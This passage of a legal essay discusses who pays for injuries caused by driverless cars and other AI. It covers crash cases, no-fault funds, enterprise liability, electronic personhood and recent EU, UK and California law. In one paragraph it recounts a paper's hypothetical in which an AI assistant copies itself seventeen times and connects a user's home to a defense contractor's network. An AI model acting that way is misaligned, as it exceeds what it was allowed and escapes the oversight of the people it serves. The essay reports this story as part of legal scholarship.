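Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, gave the US Senate Commerce Committee a simpler account in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*. Smith said that automated vehicles have drivers and "those drivers are the companies" that develop and deploy them. A company drives through its machines and its staff, such as the remote assistants who help a car that gets stuck. On this view, the problem in Vladeck's title doesn't exist, because every driverless car has a company as its principal.

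This is a sensible way to identify the defendant, and it avoids arguments about whether a car went off on a frolic. But drivers aren't liable for every accident. If Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the driver and Mrs. Arnold runs in front of its car, she still has to show that Waymo drove unreasonably. Smith was advising senators about safety and public trust, and he didn't propose a rule for accidents that happen despite reasonable driving.

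### Whether inexplicable accidents happen

The real accident that comes closest to Vladeck's gentle-braking car happened in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Kropka describes in *"Cruise"ing for "Waymo" Lawsuits* how a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but couldn't avoid hitting her. It stopped completely, then pulled out of traffic, dragging her 20 feet and pinning her under a tire.

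As in Vladeck's example, a car met an unusual situation and did something its designers would never have wanted, but investigators could explain why. Cruise's recall notice the following month said that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and made the car pull over. The first impact resembles scenario two, in which the car may have had too little room. The dragging looks like a design defect, since a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located that person.

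Cruise settled with the woman on confidential terms, so no court applied either description. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine over a false report to federal investigators. According to *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the human driver hitting her, but didn't show or mention the dragging.

An earlier death better shows how fault can stay in dispute even when the cause is known. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The police chief first said that she had come out of the shadows and that no human could have reacted in time. As Casey points out, this was the wrong comparison, because the car had sensors that work in the dark. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Casey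 writes that they blamed Uber. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, concluded in its final report that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. People had blamed the pedestrian, the company and the safety driver in turn, and better data about the car's behavior hadn't settled who was at fault.

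A closer modern equivalent of Mrs. Arnold's accident happened in Santa Monica in January 2026. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, and a Waymo robotaxi hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

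Nothing in this account is inexplicable. It also favors Waymo under Abbott's test, because the car apparently reacted better than a person would have. But that comparison starts when the child appeared. A lawyer for the child would ask whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph outside a school, and a jury could answer that without knowing anything about the software.

Waymo's school bus incidents show that finding a technical cause can be harder than Casey implies. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus. Waymo identified a software problem and said it had finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025.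 But the agency later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

So a company with complete access to its own cars and code may have misunderstood why the cars were malfunctioning, or fixed only part of the problem. Still, someone injured in such an incident would have a strong claim. Drivers must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, and failing to do so is a fault whatever the reason. The failures also recur in a common pattern, and by Vladeck's own account a court can infer a defect from such a pattern.

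None of these crashes clearly belongs in Vladeck's class of inexplicable accidents. This is decent evidence that the class is small, but these are a handful of prominent cases, which get far more investigation than an ordinary injury would. The explanations are also fairly shallow. Cruise explained in its notice that the software had misread the collision, while Huberman worries about why a learning system misreads something. Courts probably don't need that deeper explanation, because it is enough for a victim to show that the car should have stayed put. The victims most likely to go unpaid are those in scenario two, where everyone understands the accident but nobody can prove that the car should have done better.

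The bigger practical problem may be that the companies hold the evidence. Much of the public record consists of their own accounts. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. In that account, which clears the robotaxi, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle then struck the stationary Waymo.

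Smith describes a more troubling case, in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign in 2019 and hit two people, killing one. For years Tesla insisted that it didn't have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having a copy on its own servers only after an independent expert recovered the data from the vehicle. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Smith adds that the victims could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers, whose contracts would have required arbitration.

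If the expert had failed, part of that crash might have stayed unexplained only because the company hadn't handed over its records. Casey's approach offers some protection, since a jury can hold a company's silence against it, but in most states the jury doesn't have to. Vladeck's rule would offer more if courts presumed that it covered unexplained accidents, because a company that withheld its logs would then have to pay.

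## Wider strict liability, machine personhood and the choices of lawmakers

Missing logs would matter much less under a rule requiring compensation for every injury, because the victim wouldn't have to prove a defect or show that the accident was inexplicable. Abraham and Rabin (2019) proposed such a rule, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They think Vladeck "moves in the right direction". They also read him as wanting strict liability for all injuries from driverless cars, though he settles on it only for a small class of accidents.

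### Paying for every injury

Abraham and Rabin model their proposal on workers' compensation. A roofer who falls off a ladder at work collects from the employer's insurance without proving that anyone was careless, but usually can't sue the employer. Similarly, they want Congress to create a fund, paid for by manufacturers, for anyone who suffers a bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. A highly automated vehicle is one that never needs a human ready to take over, at least in the places and conditions it is built for.

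The system would start only when about 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated, a figure they offer as a placeholder. Until then, they think it would be unfair to hold driverless cars to a very different rule from the cars around them, and that early accidents will raise problems nobody can fully anticipate. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the threshold is more than 70 million. The federal inquiry into Waymo's school bus incidents covered 2,895 vehicles. Existing law could therefore govern driverless cars for decades, leaving open the gap that worries Vladeck.

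Once it started, the fund could receive many claims. Abraham and Rabin cite 2.44 million road injuries and nearly 40,000 deaths a year, and estimates that automation could cut accidents by 80% to 90%. If injuries and deaths fell by the same proportion, roughly 240,000 to 490,000 injuries and 4,000 to 8,000 deaths would remain each year. Vladeck's rule might apply to very few of these, if any.

Mrs. Arnold might still get nothing. Abraham and Rabin write that if a pedestrian steps directly in front of a driverless car, the injury doesn't arise out of the car's operation. They expect such cases to be rare, but the fund would have reason to argue for this exception whenever a pedestrian was careless. The outcome would probably depend on whether the car had room to stop, which is the issue in Vladeck's two scenarios.

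If nobody could prove a defect, an injured pedestrian who had been careful would be better off under the fund than she is today. The fund would pay her medical bills (minus modest deductibles and copays), up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for specified lasting injuries. In exchange, she could no longer sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages.

That exchange hurts some people whom existing law protects. Suppose a car's brakes fail and the car hits a 35-year-old surgeon, who loses $4 million in future earnings. Today she could recover all of it by proving that the brakes were defective. The fund would pay $1 million, unless she or the car's owner had bought extra coverage. Under Vladeck's rule she could still recover the full $4 million, because the rule does not change claims that can be proved.

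The fund may save less in legal costs than one would hope. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1991 RAND study that found a true no-fault system for ordinary car accidents would cut transaction costs from 33% to 26%. Disputes over driverless cars would probably cost more to litigate, so the saving might be larger. The fund could also pay claims without resolving the hardest engineering questions, such as whether the gentle-braking car should have turned into the wall. The manufacturer would pay for whatever injuries its programming caused, so it would have a reason to choose the option that hurt people least.

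### Physical harm and financial advice

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue extends this approach beyond cars. He would make the companies that build and deploy AI systems pay for all physical injuries arising from their use, including those from medical AI and robots. Like Abraham and Rabin, he has in mind a federal scheme, modeled on workers' compensation, that would replace lawsuits.

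Logue sets three conditions. First, the company must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, and having to pay for accidents must lead it to do so. Second, accident costs must have little influence on consumers' choices. People misjudge risks, and health insurers don't charge them more for riding in less safe robotaxis, so they have no financial reason to pick safer ones. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable, which requires losses to be mostly independent of each other. If a million cars each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 injuries and set premiums to cover them.

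Financial advice does not meet the last condition. If a million people follow an AI adviser and the stock market falls by 30%, they all lose money at once. A company that had to cover those losses would be insuring its customers against the market. Logue would instead hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and duties of loyalty, with strict liability only for failures of execution, such as selling 1,000 shares when the client asked for 100.

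This seems a better place to draw a line than Vladeck's. Courts can usually tell physical harm from financial loss, but they may need months of expert testimony to decide whether an accident can be explained. However, physical harms from AI may be less independent of one another than Logue's third condition requires, because thousands of cars can receive the same faulty update and make the same mistake. Insurers already cover some correlated losses, such as hurricane damage, though they charge for it and usually limit the coverage.

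Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that the contributions of a person and an adaptive AI system can become so entangled that courts can't trace an injury to either, and they favor strict or no-fault schemes that don't require courts to do so. They also want "safe harbors for diligent actors". These are hard to reconcile with strict liability, because if a company can avoid paying by showing diligence, its liability again depends on something like negligence.

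### Doctors, hospitals and alarm makers

Vladeck's other idea was to share the loss among the companies behind a machine. Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* extends this idea to medicine, and would treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a clinical AI system as one enterprise, strictly liable to the patient. Suppose an AI system reads a scan and misses a tumor. The patient may not know whether the software was poor, the hospital installed it badly or the doctor trusted it too much. Under Chan's proposal, she could collect damages without having to establish which of these happened.

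*Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a case Chan cites, shows why this would help. A da Vinci surgical robot malfunctioned during a prostate operation, and the patient sued its maker. The court barred a physician experienced in robotic surgery from testifying about the robot because he lacked technical knowledge of it, and the patient lost.

Chan's version is harder on some defendants than Vladeck's. A carmaker and its software supplier profit from every car they sell together, but under Chan's, a doctor who used the hospital's software exactly as instructed could owe damages for an error she had no way to detect.

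Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, suggest a narrower rule. They would make hospitals liable for negligent injuries within their systems, because medical AI performs differently from place to place and somebody has to monitor and adapt it locally. Liability would shift to a developer that kept the information needed for this work secret. The rule would give developers a reason to share information, but patients would still have to show negligence.

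In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies dealt with a more limited problem. It proposed joint liability for companies that cooperate in supplying a "commercial and technological unit". In its example, a homeowner adds one company's smart alarm to another company's smart home system, which runs on a third company's platform. A burglar breaks in and nobody alerts the police. If the homeowner can show that the fault lies somewhere among the three products, he can recover his whole loss from any of the companies. His internet provider normally wouldn't be part of the unit, even if a dropped connection might have caused the failure, because the alarm works with any provider.

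The group would look at whether the companies market their products together, how much the products depend on each other, and how exclusively they fit together. A carmaker and the firm that writes its driving software would probably qualify. But the victim would have to prove that at least one part caused the damage "in a way triggering liability". The approach would therefore help a victim who knows that a component was defective but not which one. In the gentle-braking accident, as Vladeck describes it, no component was defective, so Mrs. Arnold would have no liability to divide among the companies.

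### Suppliers, start-ups and safer machines

Abraham and Rabin don't think the law needs to involve suppliers, and would make them immune from ordinary lawsuits. Vladeck worried that a supplier that never paid for accidents would have less reason to improve its sensors. Abraham and Rabin reply that a carmaker can estimate in advance how often each component will cause accidents, then negotiate a lower price or a promise of reimbursement with the supplier.

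This works well when a large carmaker buys from a small supplier, but less well when a small carmaker licenses software from one of the world's largest technology companies, which can refuse to promise anything. The expert group also saw a danger that companies might split a product into separately supplied parts to make causes harder to trace. Joint liability removes the benefit of doing that. So does always holding the carmaker liable, as long as the carmaker is solvent.

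Abraham and Rabin expect little effect on innovation, because the potential profits from driverless cars are so large and the cost of the fund would be more predictable than that of lawsuits. They offer no estimate of either, so this is mostly a judgment about the industry. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute argues the opposite about AI-specific liability regimes in general: large companies can afford the testing, lawyers and insurance while start-ups can't, so a few dominant firms would control the technology.

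Part of this complaint is about mandatory testing and audits, which strict liability doesn't require. The insurance point is stronger, because a new company with a few hundred cars and no safety record may face high premiums even if its cars are good. But if a start-up can afford to operate only because the people it injures bear their own losses, those people are subsidizing it.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many people already have health insurance, so making companies pay for the same injuries creates duplicate coverage. If a robotaxi passenger's health plan would pay a $50,000 hospital bill, and her fare also includes a charge to cover that bill, she is paying for the same coverage twice. Geistfeld argues that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off unless the gain in safety exceeds the added cost of insurance.

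Abraham and Rabin would make their fund pay first and reimburse the health insurer. In principle, health premiums should then fall, but recovering the money takes administrative work, and premiums may not fall by the full amount. Geistfeld's objection seems strongest for passengers, who pay the higher fare, while a pedestrian who never uses robotaxis gets the extra protection without paying for it. The objection also matters much more for Logue's plan than for Vladeck's, which covers so few accidents that any duplication would be tiny.

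Special rules for driverless cars also face Abbott's complaint that strict liability penalizes the safer machine. Logue's earlier proposal for the Cato Institute would address this by making automakers liable for accidents involving all cars, including those that people drive. In the taxi example, manufacturers would owe $1 million for the ten injuries that human drivers cause and $500,000 for the robotaxis' five. The safer car would have the advantage, and no court would need to determine how many of the human drivers were negligent. But automakers such as Toyota would also have to pay for accidents caused by drunk drivers, which would make the proposal very hard to get through Congress.

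### Electronic persons and A-corps

The European Parliament took up an idea similar to Vladeck's alternative, which is to make the car itself a legal person that holds insurance. In February 2017 it asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. They argued that it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that even a corporation has humans directing it.

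The expert group rejected the idea on more practical grounds. If a car has to pay damages, someone has to give it money or buy it insurance. If its assets are too small, victims will seek damages from whoever benefits from the car, and if they are large enough to pay what existing law would require, personhood is "a mere formality". Vladeck did say who would pay the premiums, but the group's objection still applies to his proposal, because a law could make the same companies and car buyers pay for the insurance without making the car a person. The Parliament came around to this view in October 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

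*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) revived the idea for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Unlike a driverless car, which has a license plate, an agent can copy itself, call on other companies' models and disappear. In the paper's opening story, a man accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent connected his house to a defense contractor's network, and by then some of the agents involved no longer exist.

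Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and humans own. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI could act for the company only by using the company's secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the action to the company and its registered owners. They also hope to influence the AI directly. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should avoid harming people if the damages would come out of its company's budget.

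Arbel and colleagues want personhood to deter the machine itself, a purpose that Vladeck's version lacked. He wanted a defendant with an insurance policy, and the expert group was right that there are simpler ways to get one. Deterrence depends on the agent planning ahead and caring about its budget, and an agent that expected to finish its task before any lawsuit might not be deterred. The victim also still needs a rule for when the company is liable. Owners might have to pay where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but victims of Vladeck's blameless accidents could recover only from the A-corp's assets.

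Some American states have already ruled out AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's 2024 law adds plants and bodies of water to a similar list. These laws don't settle who pays when an AI injures someone. They might not prevent A-corps, since the legal person in an A-corp is the company. Legislators in Missouri and Ohio have proposed bans that would also generally make the AI's owner or user responsible for harm, an outcome Vladeck wanted to avoid.

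### What lawmakers have enacted

Nobody has enacted Vladeck's rule. The laws that come closest differ mainly in what a victim has to prove.

| Law | What the victim must prove | Who pays | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | A defect that caused the harm, though a court may presume either | The manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component | Strict liability with a defect requirement |
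| Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | That an insured automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The vehicle's insurer | Strict liability without a defect requirement |
| California's AB 316 | Whatever existing law requires | Whoever is liable under existing law | Removal of one defense |

The European directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. As Mukherjee and Chang note, it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. This settles a question in Europe that American courts are still working out. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A carmaker would therefore struggle to argue that its car had no defect when it left the factory and only later learned to brake too gently.

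The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. These rules would have been useful to the people who waited years for Tesla's crash data. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect is likely.

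But the manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions. If it persuades the court that gentle braking was as safe as the public was entitled to expect, Mrs. Arnold loses. The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though a member state can remove that defense. The expert group had wanted to abolish it for new digital technologies.

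The group had also recommended strict liability for whoever operates a risky machine in public, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot. The EU has no such general rule, but many member states already apply strict liability to motor vehicles. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was careless, and must be insured. Mrs. Arnold could claim there without proving a defect, though a court might reduce her damages, perhaps to nothing, because she ran into the road. Vladeck presented the idea as a major departure for American law, but it is fairly ordinary in parts of Europe, where it applies to all cars and the keeper pays.

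Great Britain wrote a similar rule specifically for automated vehicles. Under the 2018 act, the insurer compensates anyone injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim needn't show a defect or fault. The victim's carelessness reduces the payment. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is liable under ordinary law, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up the system for authorizing these vehicles, and the government has planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027.

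Insurance of this kind would compensate the victim of an inexplicable accident with much less argument than Vladeck's rule, because the victim wouldn't have to show that the accident was inexplicable. But after such an accident, the insurer would have no defect or fault on which to base a claim against the manufacturer, so it would bear the cost and pass it on to vehicle owners through their premiums. Vladeck was open to such insurance, but Abraham and Rabin object that owners can't control how the car drives, so charging them does little to improve safety. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a robotaxi company that both develops and runs its cars, because it would pay the premiums itself.

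California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the problem named in the title of Vladeck's essay. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a 2024 case, a British Columbia tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, several American states have considered bills to make companies liable for such misinformation, and bills in Illinois, New York and other states deal with product liability for AI systems.

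AB 316 would do little to help Mrs. Arnold, because a carmaker can defend itself without claiming that its car acted on its own. The law still allows it to argue that the car had no defect and that nobody was negligent, to dispute causation, and to point to the victim's own carelessness.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that federal AI legislation was moving slowly and that lawsuits were one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term. An American pedestrian who sues still usually has to prove a defect or somebody's negligence.
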